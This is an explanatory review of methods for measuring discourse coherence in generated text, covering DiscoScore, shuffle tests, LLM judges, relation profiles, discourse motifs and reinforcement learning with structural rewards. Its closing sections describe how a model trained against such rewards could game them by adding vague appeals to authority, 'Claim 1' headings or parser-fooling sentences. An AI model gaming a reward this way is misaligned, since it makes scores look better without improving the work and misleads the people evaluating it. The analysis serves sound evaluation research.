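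Gupta and colleagues also had people rate 100 stories from each of their two final sets, but raters were again told to judge coherence only by whether each sentence was related in meaning to the previous one. They rated logical cause and effect separately, as part of plot. In one set, both annotators rated plot lower than relatedness, by 0.6 and 0.8 points out of 5. In the other set, one annotator did the same and the other rated the two about equally. Similarity may have been adequate for choosing a model that stays on its subject, but calling it "discourse coherence" is misleading.

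In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what sentence vectors miss. They damaged 500 human-written passages in nine ways, such as adding contradictions, reversing causes, changing the topic and shuffling the sentences. They also made harmless paraphrases of the passages, then used each metric to compare the altered passages with a large collection of other human writing.

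With vectors from MiniLM, a small and widely used model, the metric detected changes of topic, but contradictions and reversed causes affected it no more than the paraphrases did. Three newer vector models with seven or eight billion parameters also failed to detect reversed causes, even when instructed to represent the passage's logical coherence. These metrics use one vector for a whole passage instead of comparing neighbouring sentences, but they have the same weakness because reversing a cause does not change what the passage is about.

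Other proxies for coherence have similar gaps. *Discourse Coherence and Response-Guided Context Rewriting for Multi-Party Dialogue Generation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) measures coherence in conversations among several people as the average probability that a classifier gives to the right addressee of each message. A message that begins with the addressee's name could score well even if it has little to do with the conversation. The paper uses the score to train a program that rewrites messages, so the program might learn to add names instead of making the conversation more logical.

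### Repeated nouns in DiscoScore

*DiscoScore* (Zhao, Strube and Eger, 2022) is a metric based on Centering Theory, which is about keeping the same entity in focus. It compares a generated summary or translation with a reference written by a person. The simplest version counts every noun as a focus, and another groups nouns with similar meanings.

For each focus v, the program adds up the BERT vectors of all the places where it occurs. It does this once for the generated text and once for the reference, then measures the distance between the two sums:

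DS-Focus = (1/N) × Σ |F<sub>generated</sub>(v) − F<sub>reference</sub>(v)|

The sum runs over the foci that appear in both texts, and N is the number of foci in the generated text. A smaller distance is better. Because the program adds the vectors instead of averaging them, the score depends heavily on how often each noun occurs. If the reference mentions an offer once and the summary mentions it three times, the summary's vector will be roughly three times as long. As printed, the formula also gives a distance of zero, the best possible value, to a text that shares no nouns with the reference.

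A second version of DiscoScore links any two sentences that share a focus, and gives the link more weight when they are close together. It combines the vectors of linked sentences and uses cosine similarity to compare the result with the one computed the same way for the reference.

Repetition is a useful sign of a bad summary. On SummEval, a collection of generated summaries with human ratings, Zhao and colleagues' measure of noun repetition was about 6 for generated summaries and about 2.5 for human ones. The noun version of DS-Focus had a rank correlation of 0.76 with people's coherence ratings of whole systems. Ignoring ties, this means it ranked about 88 per cent of pairs of systems in the same order as people did. The figure was about 80 per cent for BARTScore, a strong metric that uses a language model's probabilities, and about 65 per cent for BERTScore, which compares word vectors.

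DiscoScore probably tracked overall quality rather than coherence in particular, though, since it correlated even more strongly with fluency (0.79) and relevance (0.82) than with coherence. It also had no advantage in judging individual summaries. Zhao and colleagues suggest that focusing on nouns may not be enough for that, and mention connectives as a possible addition.

Comparing nouns does not show which event caused the other. "The strike caused the shortage" and "The shortage caused the strike" contain the same nouns the same number of times. The score would still change a little, because BERT's vectors depend on the surrounding words. The human-written reference also helps somewhat, because a reversal usually makes the text less similar to it, but so would a different explanation that was equally valid. Related sentences can also go unlinked. "It rained all night. The match is off"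 gets no link between its sentences because they share no noun, even though the first explains the second.

### Original or shuffled?

In the shuffle test, a program must tell an article from a copy with its sentences in random order. The test needs no human ratings, because shuffling an article produces the incoherent version, and for years it was the standard test of coherence models. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (Laban, Dai and colleagues, 2021) showed how easy the test had become. The language model RoBERTa-large reached 97.8 per cent accuracy after training on shuffled *Wall Street Journal* articles for about ten minutes on one graphics card. A year earlier, a BERT-based model in *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models* (Farag, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) had reached 97.1 per cent.

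On the everyday writing in GCDC, a RoBERTa model matched only about 60 per cent of the human ratings. This figure isn't directly comparable with scores on shuffling tests, but detecting shuffled text is in itself an easier task.

One reason is that a shuffle breaks up almost every pair of adjacent sentences. In an article of n sentences, each of the n − 1 adjacent pairs has a 1/n chance of staying together in the same order. On average, (n − 1)/n pairs remain, which is less than one however long the article is. In a 20-sentence article, about 18 of the 19 pairs are new.

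Suppose a classifier detects 15 per cent of bad joins. In a shuffled article with 18 bad joins, it would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.85<sup>18</sup>). In an article with a single bad join, it would find it 15 per cent of the time. This calculation leaves out false alarms and treats the joins as independent, but it shows how a weak detector can do very well on shuffled text.

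Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2020) tested five coherence models in *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*. The best was right 93 per cent of the time when the whole article was shuffled, but 67 per cent of the time when only one group of three sentences was changed.

A classifier can also learn signs of shuffling that have little to do with relations. An article that opens with "He also said" is probably out of order, whatever comes next. Laban and colleagues therefore argue against training a coherence model on shuffled text and then testing it on the same task. They instead used language models that had not been trained on the task, and treated the text with the lower probability as the shuffled one. The medium-sized GPT-2 was right for 91.2 per cent of the *Journal* articles, compared with 47.2 per cent for the small model and 73.2 per cent for the large one, so the result depends a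 lot on the model.

They then made the test harder by shuffling blocks of consecutive sentences. With blocks of five, most sentences still follow the right one, and the errors are in the order of the blocks. As the blocks grew from one sentence to five, GPT-2's average accuracy over news, legal texts and Reddit stories fell from 94.5 to 77.9 per cent. On the Reddit stories alone it fell to 53.8 per cent, close to chance. People's accuracy on the news articles fell only from 97.5 to 94 per cent, though they took about 40 per cent longer with the larger blocks. GPT-2 evidently relied much more than people did on the links between neighbouring sentences.

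Beyer and colleagues found a related weakness in tests on short stories. When they used the smallest GPT-2 to score every sentence, the original order scored better than the shuffled one 86 per cent of the time. When they scored only the last sentence, after either an ordered or a shuffled beginning, the ordered version scored better half the time, which is chance level.

Some of those shuffled stories were still coherent. In one, the narrator's friends love dancing and always invite him. He finally goes along, dances terribly and breaks a friend's toe. The next weekend they ask him to stay at home. The shuffled version starts with the evening out and mentions the friends' love of dancing afterwards. That is a normal way to tell the story, but a model that accepts it gets the item wrong.

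### From shuffled news to real faults

Mohiuddin and colleagues also tested their models on a practical task. The five models trained on shuffled news had to choose between a human translation of a news article and a machine translation from 2017 or 2018. In a separate check of 100 samples, people consistently found the human translation more coherent. The table gives each model's accuracy on both tasks, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

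| Model | Original or shuffled news | Human or machine translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity grid | 81.6% | 51.8% |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4% | 54.8% |
| Neural entity grid with word vectors | 88.5% | 49.3% |
| Transferable model | 91.8% | 48.7% |
| Unified model | 93.2% | 43.4% |

The model that performed best on shuffled news had the worst results on translations. Machine translation systems of that time mostly translated one sentence at a time, so both translations had their sentences in the same order, and a model that had learned about order could not use it to distinguish them.

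When Mohiuddin and colleagues retrained the models on pairs of translations, the unified model rose to 77.4 per cent, while the others stayed between 49 and 58. This shows that the choice of training examples matters, but not that the unified model had learned about coherence. In one of the machine translations, protesters "have taken deadly weapons coup", and a model could learn to reject such wording without comparing one sentence with another.

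Replacing sentences instead of reordering them has a similar limit. Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Neural Net Models of Open-domain Discourse Coherence*, trained a classifier on passages whose middle sentence they had swapped for a random one. It was about 96 per cent accurate on accident and earthquake reports, but much less accurate on text not limited to one subject. They explain that random sentences cover only a tiny part of the ways a passage can go wrong.

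This is a serious problem for evaluating current language models, whose sentences nearly always stay on topic. A classifier trained on either kind of damage has probably seen few examples of faults such as a "so" between two facts when the second doesn't follow from the first.

### Asking a language model for a rating

An LLM judge, a large language model asked to rate a text, does not have this limitation because it processes the connectives along with the rest of the text, and its training covers a great deal about causes and expectations. An evaluator still needs to know whether the rating falls when a discourse relation in the text does not hold.

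de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, borrowed a method from reading research called the contradiction paradigm. The experimenter writes two versions of a story that are identical except for one early passage. In one version, that passage makes Mary a committed vegetarian. Later, in both versions, she orders a cheeseburger. Any difference in how people respond to the order must come from what they read earlier. Psychologists found in the 1990s that readers detect such a conflict immediately, even when the sentence fits the ones just before it.

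The researchers used 25 pairs of stories, 18 from a psychological study and seven that they wrote with help from Claude. They tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, two of which reasoned before answering. Each model rated the coherence of every story from 1 to 7 under 30 variations of the prompt.

The largest average gap in score between coherent and contradictory stories was 1.66 points, from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Four of the six models had a gap of less than one point, and the smallest was 0.04. Asking whether it was true or false that the story was coherent didn't improve the results. The reasoning models sometimes flagged harmless details, such as a man exercising before and after his walks.

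The models' internal activity separated the two versions much better. De Langis and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activity at the end of the contradictory sentence. It was 80 to 96 per cent accurate, depending on the model, compared with 60 to 82 per cent for a probe at the end of the story. Information about the contradiction may have faded by the time the model gave its rating, or it may have remained at the earlier position and the model made little use of it.

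The probe's results do not establish that the models recognised the contradiction and failed to report it. The researchers trained the probe on labelled stories and specified where to look, whereas a judge has to find the fault alone. The probe may also have detected surprise rather than contradiction, and de Langis and colleagues point out that good stories depend on unexpected events.

The models also reacted more strongly when an event clashed with its setting, such as a man wearing faded jeans to a formal restaurant, than when a character acted against a trait. A model can learn about restaurants in training, but it can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story. If this weakness extends to concessions, a model used as a judge will be worse at assessing "although" when the expectation being denied comes from the text itself. Such expectations are common in fiction and in arguments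 that build on their own premises.

De Langis and colleagues found no such difference in people's reading times. This is weak evidence because the times they compared combine the coherent and contradictory versions, so they don't measure how much each kind of conflict slowed people down.

### Stronger judges and human raters

None of the six was a frontier model, and the researchers ran the two largest in a compressed form. In a more recent test, Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, to rate their damaged passages from 0 to 10. They also ran the model with G-Eval, which gives the judge fixed evaluation steps and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probability.

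Both judges detected all nine kinds of damage at the highest severity. Liu and colleagues express each result in units of the random variation between two sets of undamaged human text, and the table gives some of these results.

| Change to the passages | Direct rating | G-Eval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless paraphrase | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reversed cause | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| Contradiction | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| Change of topic | 16.9 | 18.8 |
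| Shuffled sentences | 28.1 | 41.4 |

A judge of moderate size can respond to faults that sentence vectors miss. Both judges respond less to reversed causes than to any other of the nine faults, but still far more than to paraphrases.

However, these are differences between average ratings for hundreds of passages, and an average can be informative when single ratings are not. Suppose that damage lowers the ratings by 0.4 of their standard deviation. With 500 damaged and 500 undamaged passages, the difference in averages would be over six times its standard error, which is very strong evidence that damage lowers ratings. But a randomly chosen damaged passage would get a lower rating than a randomly chosen undamaged one only about 61 per cent of the time.

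The alterations made to the test texts did not always match their names. Liu and colleagues' printed example of a reversed cause changes "You may opt out at any time" to "You may opt in at any time", which reverses the meaning, but neither sentence states a cause. Their example of a broken transition adds that the moon is made of green cheese, which is easier to spot than a poorly chosen "therefore". Neither they nor de Langis and colleagues changed only the connective, so these studies don't show whether a judge would penalise a false "because".

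Comparisons with human raters are more encouraging. Naismith and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could give coherence ratings comparable to those of human experts. This is consistent with the weak results on planted contradictions, because texts differ in many ways and two raters can agree on which are better organised even if one overlooks an occasional false link. Agreement on whole texts is good evidence for using a judge to rank writing of very mixed quality, but weaker evidence for using one to compare two strong language models, whose texts may differ only in a few relations.

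A judge's scores also mean little by themselves. Liu and colleagues' judge gave human web text an average score of 3.96 out of 10. They had packed the text into stretches of 512 tokens (word pieces), which probably lowered the score, so an evaluator should present generated and human text in the same format.

Liu and colleagues also propose a metric, CHORD, which puts each passage into a prompt that mentions coherence and the ordering of ideas and records the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt. It then measures how far the states for a generated collection are from those for human writing. CHORD doesn't label relations or use ratings. With Qwen3.5-27B, its response was 84.3 for contradictions and 25.6 for reversed causes, compared with 6.0 for paraphrases.

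A metric can respond to broken relations without identifying them. But a large distance in CHORD means only that one collection differs from another in ways that the model represents, which may include style or subject. It doesn't show which sentence is faulty or what is wrong with it.

### Testing a metric by damaging relations

An evaluator can find out whether a metric responds to relations by altering some and scoring the results. The starting point is a set of passages by people, each with a relation that readers agree on. For a causal relation, the versions might look like this:

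| Version | Example | Expected effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | The match is off because it rained all night. | – |
| Harmless change | The match is off since it rained all night. | Little or none |
| Connective deleted | The match is off. It rained all night. | Little or none |
| Wrong connective | The match is off although it rained all night. | Clear fall |
| Cause and effect reversed | It rained all night because the match is off. | Clear fall |

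The cosine similarity between the vectors of the two clauses cannot distinguish the five versions, because all five contain the same two clauses.

Changing the order of the clauses does not by itself reverse the cause. "It rained all night, so the match is off" mentions the rain first, but the rain is still the cause, so this sentence would make another good harmless version.

How much the score should fall when a connective is deleted depends on the relation it marks. Judging by Murray's ratings, deleting "although" should lower the score more than deleting "because". If deleting "because" lowers the score as much as replacing it with "although", the metric may be rewarding the mere presence of connectives.

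The harmless versions are essential because some metrics respond to any editing. Liu and colleagues found that MAUVE, which compares collections of generated and human text, responded almost as strongly to harmless paraphrases (27.3) as to contradictions (27.6) when they used vectors from GPT-2.

A metric that scores single texts can be judged by the share of passages in which it scores the damaged version lower than the harmless one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With 100 passages, a share above about 60 per cent is unlikely to be luck, though a useful metric should do much better. Results for causes, contrasts and concessions should be reported separately. LLM judges often give both versions the same whole number, so it helps to average their ratings over several wordings of the prompt and count any remaining tie as half a correct answer.

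People should check that the altered passages are less coherent than the originals before the metric scores them. Farag and colleagues replaced the second sentence of two-sentence stories with one from a different story and asked two people which version was more coherent. They chose the original 94.5 per cent of the time, so even this crude change sometimes left a plausible story. Changing a connective will do so more often, especially when the reader can imagine background that makes the new connective fit.

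The evaluator should then repeat the test with the altered sentence inside texts as long as the ones the metric will be used on, because a judge that rejects the two-clause example may still give the top score to a page that contains it. Placing a single fault near the beginning, the middle or the end shows whether its position affects the score, and adding a second and third shows whether the score keeps falling. A metric that fails these tests may still measure topic or repetition well, and the evaluator can report it as a measure of those.

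## Comparing relation patterns with human writing and training on them

An evaluator can count how often people and language models use each type of discourse relation without deciding whether any particular relation is valid. Counting is easy once a parser has labelled the texts, and it can reveal habits that don't show in a single sentence. Some researchers have also rewarded a language model for producing human-like patterns. This is a good way to improve coherence only if text with more human-like patterns is also more coherent.

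### Building and comparing profiles

A relation profile gives the share of each type of relation in a text or collection. If a text has 50 relations and 20 of them are elaborations, the share of elaboration is 0.4. For a collection, an evaluator can pool all the relations or calculate a profile for each text and average the profiles. Pooling gives a text with 200 relations ten times the influence of a text with 20, so averaging is usually better for describing a typical text.

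The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two profiles are:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log<sub>2</sub>(p/m) + ½ Σ q log<sub>2</sub>(q/m)

Here p and q are the shares of one relation in the two profiles, m is the average of p and q, and each sum runs over all the relations. A share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 if the profiles are identical and 1 if they have no relation in common. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares p directly with q, so it becomes infinite if a relation in the first profile is missing from the second. Comparing each profile with the average avoids this.

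The profiles below are invented. Attribution is the relation between a reporting clause, such as "the bank said", and what was said.

| Relation | Human share | Model share | Average | Contribution to the divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elaboration | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| Attribution | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.038 |
| Cause | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.012 |
| Temporal | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.012 |
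| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.077 |

Attribution contributes ½ × 0.30 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.30/0.20) + ½ × 0.10 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.10/0.20) = 0.088 − 0.050 = 0.038. Elaboration also differs by 20 percentage points but contributes less than half as much, because the divergence depends on proportional as well as absolute differences. In this example, people use attribution three times as often as the model, while the model uses elaboration only 1.5 times as often as people.

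Chance alone produces some divergence. If two samples of n relations come from the same profile with k types, the expected divergence is roughly (k − 1)/(2.8n). With 18 types and 100 relations in each sample, that is 17/280, or about 0.06, so a divergence of 0.077 between two such samples would be weak evidence of a real difference. With 2,000 relations in each, the expected divergence falls to about 0.003. The formula assumes that relations are independent, but relations from the same text are not. A more reliable check is to shuffle whole texts between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

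### Matching genre, topic and length

Comparing human restaurant reviews with generated essays would mostly measure the difference between the two genres. Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, parsed pairs of human and generated texts from several sources, including Yelp reviews, arguments on Reddit and news. Relation patterns varied much more between genres in the human texts than in the generated ones. In the reviews, people used more temporal and evaluation relations, while the models gave more background about the place.

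Pooling genres can hide differences between human and model text, even when both collections contain the same mixture of genres. Suppose temporal relations make up 15 per cent of the relations in human reviews and 5 per cent in human reports, while a model uses 10 per cent in both. With equal numbers of relations from each genre, the pooled share is 10 per cent for both people and the model. The divergence for that relation is zero, although the model uses too few temporal relations in reviews and too many in reports. Evaluators should therefore compare the profiles within each genre before combining the results.

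Topic matters for similar reasons. An article about a court case will quote more people than one about gardening, whoever writes it. Length matters because a one-paragraph text has no joins between paragraphs, which tend to have different labels from joins between clauses. Attribution, for instance, usually connects two parts of one sentence. The simplest way to match all three is to give the model the question or headline that the human writer worked from, ask for the same kind of text at the same length, and compare each human text with the model's version.

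### More causes or fewer?

*Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares relation patterns in HART, a dataset of 16,000 texts divided equally among research papers, essays, news and other writing. People wrote 4,000 of the texts, and another 4,000 were written by people and then polished by a language model. Nearly 7,000 are fully generated, and about 1,000 were generated and then revised by people or editing tools. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

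The researchers labelled the relations with an RST parser that uses 18 types. For each relation, they then calculated a z-score:

z = (average share in one kind of text − average share in all texts) / standard deviation

Attribution and temporal relations were more common than average in human text, while elaboration and cause were more common in generated text. Attribution stayed common in human text after polishing, and elaboration stayed common in generated text after revision. Li and colleagues conclude that an editor changes the wording but mostly leaves the author's organisation in place.

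They also compared each text with its variants, using the cosine similarity of their relation counts. Human texts had an average similarity of 0.92 to their polished versions and 0.84 to generated counterparts. Generated texts had a similarity of 0.95 to their revised versions. This fits the conclusion, but a light edit would be expected to change the relations less than writing a new text. The figure of 0.84 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two people's texts on the same subject would be. Cosine similarity can also be high despite large differences in individual relations. The invented profiles above have a cosine of 0.87, although attribution is three times as frequent in one as in the other.

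The result for causes and the seemingly opposite one from Hemmatian and colleagues could both be true, even if the way models write has not changed, because the two studies used different measures. Hemmatian and colleagues counted relations per document and found about twice as many cause-effect relations in human documents as in those by Grover or GPT-3. The HART analysis used shares of all relations. Grover's documents would have had a larger share of causes than the human ones if they contained less than 48 per cent as many relations overall.

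Shares also affect one another because they add up to one. Suppose two texts each have 10 causes among 100 relations, and the author of one text adds 25 attributions. The share of causes in that text falls from 10 to 8 per cent, although it still has 10 causes. Human writers' frequent attributions could therefore make models seem to use more causes than people do. Recalculating the shares without attribution, or counting relations per hundred clauses, would show how much of the difference remains.

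A real change in the models is also plausible. Developers trained the models in HART to answer questions and give explanations, which may have taught them to state causes more often than Grover or GPT-3 did. The genres also differ. The earlier corpus covers debates about legalising marijuana, which invite arguments about effects, whereas HART includes research papers and other writing in which humans may state causes less often.

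The remaining explanation is the labelling method. Unlike the human annotators, the parser couldn't reject causal links that made no sense, and it may have missed more of the causal links in human writing if people left them implicit. Its labels also separate cause from explanation, so the cause figures may omit some links that the earlier annotators would have counted as cause-effect.

Li and colleagues did try a second parser, but only to test RACE, their program for identifying the four kinds of text. RACE's performance hardly changed, which shows that it works with either parser. The test doesn't show that both parsers find causes equally well in human and generated text.

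Newer models probably state more causes than GPT-3 did, at least causes marked by a connective. The size of the increase is unknown, and running one parser on both collections would be a first step towards measuring it. The HART analysis gives no evidence that the extra causes are valid.

### Small patterns in the tree

A relation profile discards the arrangement of the relations. These two texts each have one cause and one elaboration:

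- The match is off because it rained all night. The next one is on Saturday.
- The match is off because it rained all night. The rain started at six.

In the first example, the elaboration adds information about the match, so it attaches to the whole first sentence. In the second, it adds information about the rain, so it belongs inside the satellite that gives the cause. The RST trees therefore differ, but the profiles are identical, so their divergence is zero.

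This kind of difference shows up in discourse motifs, which are small patterns of connected relations that recur in RST trees, such as a cause whose satellite contains an elaboration. In *Threads of Subtlety* (2024), Zae Myung Kim and others used motifs to detect generated text. Their program turns each tree into a graph whose nodes are single EDUs or groups of them, then counts the patterns formed by one, two or three relations. Das and colleagues used the same approach and divided each motif's count by the number of links in the graph, so that texts wouldn't score higher just for being long.

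To find motifs typical of human or generated writing, the program gives more weight to a motif if it is frequent in one text but absent from most others, much as search engines weight words. The program keeps the motifs whose weight is at least one standard deviation above a baseline. A classifier can use these motifs, along with the text itself, to predict whether the text is human or generated.

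Motifs capture more of a text's organisation than a profile does, but they need more data. With 18 relations, there are 18 × 18 = 324 ways to place one relation directly above another, even ignoring which side is the nucleus. For a chain of three, there are 5,832. Most of these will be rare or absent in an ordinary text. Parser errors also affect motifs more than profiles. If a parser labels 60 per cent of joins correctly and its errors are independent, it will get both relations in a pair right only 36 per cent of the time.

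The evidence that motifs improve detection is mixed. Li and colleagues adapted the motif classifier to sort HART texts into the four kinds and compared it with RoBERTa, which uses only the text. They measured the share of each kind that a program could identify while mislabelling no more than 1 per cent of other texts as that kind. The motif classifier averaged 77.2 per cent and RoBERTa 75.4. But some texts in the test set were variants of texts in the training set. When the researchers kept all variants of a text in the same set, the motif classifier fell to 62.8 per cent, while RoBERTa scored 78.6.

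The classifiers differ in other ways, so the drop doesn't show that motifs are useless. RACE, which uses the whole labelled tree, scored 81.9 per cent on the stricter test. On the original test, removing the relation labels lowered its average score from 83.1 to 79.0 per cent, though repeated runs without the labels varied by about three points. The labels evidently contain some information about who wrote a text, but a detector can do well without them.

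### How essays develop from paragraph to paragraph

Parsers are least reliable on the relations between large parts of a text. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied these relations by labelling the function of each paragraph instead of building trees. The human texts were 1,039 responses to 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer responses from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. Five model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions, so the comparison is well matched for topic and genre.

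A Gemini model labelled each paragraph's function as thesis, support, counterclaim, rebuttal, concession, reframing, implication, proposal or none of these. The researchers looked at where each function appeared in the essay and what came after it. Essays that the models wrote from the debate question alone were more likely than human ones to open with a thesis, move to support and end with a proposal. The table shows what followed a supporting paragraph.

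| Next paragraph | *New York Times*, people | *New York Times*, models | *Boston Review*, people | *Boston Review*, models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| A proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |

People stayed with their evidence for longer, while the models were more than twice as likely to go straight to a recommendation. Asking for a varied set of essays didn't change this much, and neither did giving the model a particular writer's main argument, background and tone. When paragraphs were separately labelled by how they were written, 71.5 per cent of human paragraphs in the *Times* debates were argumentation, and the rest were exposition, narration or description. About 89 per cent of the models' paragraphs were argumentation, even with this extra guidance.

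This is good evidence of a difference in organisation, and it doesn't depend on an RST parser. Gemini, a language model, assigned the labels and also wrote some of the essays, so its labelling errors could differ between the two groups. But the same pattern appears in both publications, where the median human text is about 350 words long in one and 1,150 in the other.

The study also found little variety between the models' essays. In the *Times* debates, 65.3 per cent of human main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models' arguments. Average profiles can't capture this kind of sameness. If every generated essay had the average human profile, the divergence between the two collections' average profiles would be zero, even though only the human essays varied. An evaluator should therefore compare how much individual profiles vary as well as their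 averages.

The generated essays can still be coherent. Many teachers recommend stating a thesis, supporting it and ending with a proposal, and readers can follow such an essay easily. Kim and colleagues also used six automatic evaluators to compare 550 pairs of human and generated essays with the same main argument. Five favoured the generated essay in at least 89 per cent of debates, and the sixth, trained on preferences about creative writing, showed no clear preference. Automatic evaluators aren't readers, but most of these favoured the essays with less human-like structure, which is a reason not to treat distance from human writing as a measure of poor quality.

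### Rewarding human-like structure

*Align to Structure* (Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) turned the comparison with human writing into a training method. Its lead researcher, Zae Myung Kim, also worked on motifs, and the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published the paper in March 2026. The team trained a Qwen2 model of 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, on about 26,000 essay prompts. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a text, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat highly rewarded choices.

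The researchers tested two kinds of reward. For the first, a larger Qwen2 model rated each essay from 0 to 5 for logical flow, organisation and balance, and the reward was the average. To check these ratings, they compared them with experts' grades for high-school students' essays and found moderate correlations of 0.47 for coherence and 0.44 for organisation.

The second reward used discourse relations:

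1. The program divided an essay at paragraph breaks into chunks of about 400 to 512 tokens, because the RST parser couldn't process longer texts.
2. The parser built a separate tree for each chunk.
3. The program counted the motifs in each tree and combined the counts.
4. A classifier received the counts and the text of the essay and estimated whether a person had written it. A more human-like result earned a higher reward.

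The researchers had trained the classifier on existing human and generated texts, plus new human essays and 5,000 essays by the original Qwen2 model. They reduced the reward for essays shorter than requested.

A single reward at the end of a long essay does little to show which parts earned it, so the team added small rewards for tokens in motifs typical of human writing. Each motif is worth ½ in total, split equally among its tokens. In the paper's illustration, each token gets 1/6 in a three-token motif and 1/4 in a two-token motif, while the whole text earns 0.85 from the classifier. If full essays work the same way, a few motifs could together be worth more than the classifier's reward for the essay. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model's probabilities limits how far the model can exploit this.

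The proportion of human-like motifs rose during training with the first reward, then levelled off after about 50 batches. It slowly declined with an ordinary reward based on human preferences. The model trained on the first reward also used more connectives and added more section headings, such as "Claim 1" and "Claim 2".

The team had GPT-4o compare the quality of 700-token essays written for 1,000 test prompts, with the candidates in random order. Both structural rewards produced better essays than the original model and the model trained on human preferences, and the motif-based reward worked best. Training on one structural reward and then the other helped only slightly. The better model won between 51 and 67 per cent of comparisons, depending on the pair. With 1,000 prompts the margin of error is about three points, so the closest results could be due to chance.

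The second test was summarising long US government reports. It used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by an expert.

| Training | Single words | Word pairs | Longest common sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original model | 53.21 | 20.13 | 50.39 |
| Human preferences | 53.25 | 20.25 | 50.47 |
| Ratings of flow, organisation and balance | 55.45 | 21.43 | 52.30 |
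| Motif-based classifier | 55.86 | 21.72 | 52.81 |

The structural rewards clearly increased the overlap, but overlap doesn't measure coherence, because a summary with its sentences in a confusing order would keep all its matching words and most of its matching word pairs. ROUGE scores also tend to rise when a summary that was too short gets closer to the expected length. The training discouraged short answers, so longer summaries might explain part of the gain.

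The two rewards had little or no correlation across the generated essays. Kim and colleagues infer that they measure complementary aspects of structure. But if both were good measures of coherence, essays that scored well on one should tend to score well on the other, so at least one must mostly reflect something else. The classifier's reward could mostly reflect style, because the classifier processes the text as well as the motifs and learned from thousands of essays by the model being trained. The model could therefore raise its reward simply by using fewer of its characteristic words and phrases.

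Two printed essays by the trained models illustrate the problem. The prompt asked for an argument against the view that there is no universal right or wrong. The shorter essay concludes that "there may be no universal right or wrong perspective", which concedes the point it was supposed to refute. The longer one introduces relativism in its first paragraph and again in its sixth, as if for the first time, and concludes only that the view is a common one. Most sentences connect reasonably well to their neighbours, but the conclusions do not fulfil the task set at the beginning. The motif counts contain no information about relations over that distance because the essays are parsed in chunks.

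Two essays are too few to show how often this happens, and a larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. The researchers chose automatic judging because rating long essays by hand is slow and can be inconsistent. The experiment shows that the rewards changed the structure of the essays and that GPT-4o judged them more favorably, but without human ratings it doesn't show that people would find them more coherent.

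### Resemblance without coherence

A text can match human writing exactly in its relations and still make no sense. Take two sound explanations:

- The match is off because it rained all night. The soup is salty because the lid fell off the salt.

Now exchange the causes:

- The match is off because the lid fell off the salt. The soup is salty because it rained all night.

An analysis that treats each "because" as marking a cause gives both versions the same tree, so their profiles and motifs are identical and the divergence is zero. The same exchange would leave the divergence at zero in a text of any length, because the counts record which labels occur and how they are arranged, but not whether the clauses under each label belong together.

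The reverse case, a coherent text whose profile diverges from the human one, is just as common. A recipe consists mostly of steps in order. If its profile is 90 per cent temporal and 10 per cent elaboration, its divergence from the invented human profile above is 0.44, nearly six times the model's. Matching for genre would solve this problem for recipes, but an essay that organises its argument in an unusual way could still diverge from the profile of other essays.

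Resemblance to human relation patterns can still be weak evidence of coherence in texts that nobody has optimised for that resemblance. The link Hemmatian and colleagues found between relations and quality ratings suggests this, but it depended on how those models happened to fail.

Training a model against the score can break the score's connection with coherence. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Reinforcement learning favours any change that raises the reward, including changes that are much easier than reasoning better. The model in the invented example, which uses too little attribution, could insert "experts say" or "many people believe" before 20 of its claims for every 100 relations. Its profile would become 50 per cent elaboration, 25 per cent attribution, 17 per cent cause and 8 per cent temporal. The score would improve, with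 the divergence falling from 0.077 to 0.030, but the text would still contain every faulty relation, along with 20 vague appeals to authority.

The headings in *Align to Structure* may be a mild case of this. A heading such as "Claim 1" makes an essay look organised to a rater whether or not the essay develops the claim. A model could also learn to write sentences that the parser mislabels as human-like motifs, since the reward depends on the parser's output rather than on the true relations. A penalty for drifting from the original model slows such changes but doesn't distinguish them from real improvements.

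After this kind of training, a human-like profile mainly shows that the training worked. Evaluating the model with the classifier used to reward it would be circular, and Kim and colleagues sensibly used other measures. But GPT-4o may favour headings and connectives, and *Argument Collapse* shows that automatic evaluators can prefer essays for reasons unrelated to how human their structure is.

In a fairer test, people would compare essays written before and after training, without knowing which were which, and judge whether the individual relations are valid and whether each conclusion follows from the essay as a whole. To test whether the motifs caused any improvement, researchers could train a second model with a classifier that receives only the text, and a third with rewards for randomly chosen motifs. If all three models improved equally, the gain would have come from something other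 than human-like discourse relations, such as practice at writing long essays.
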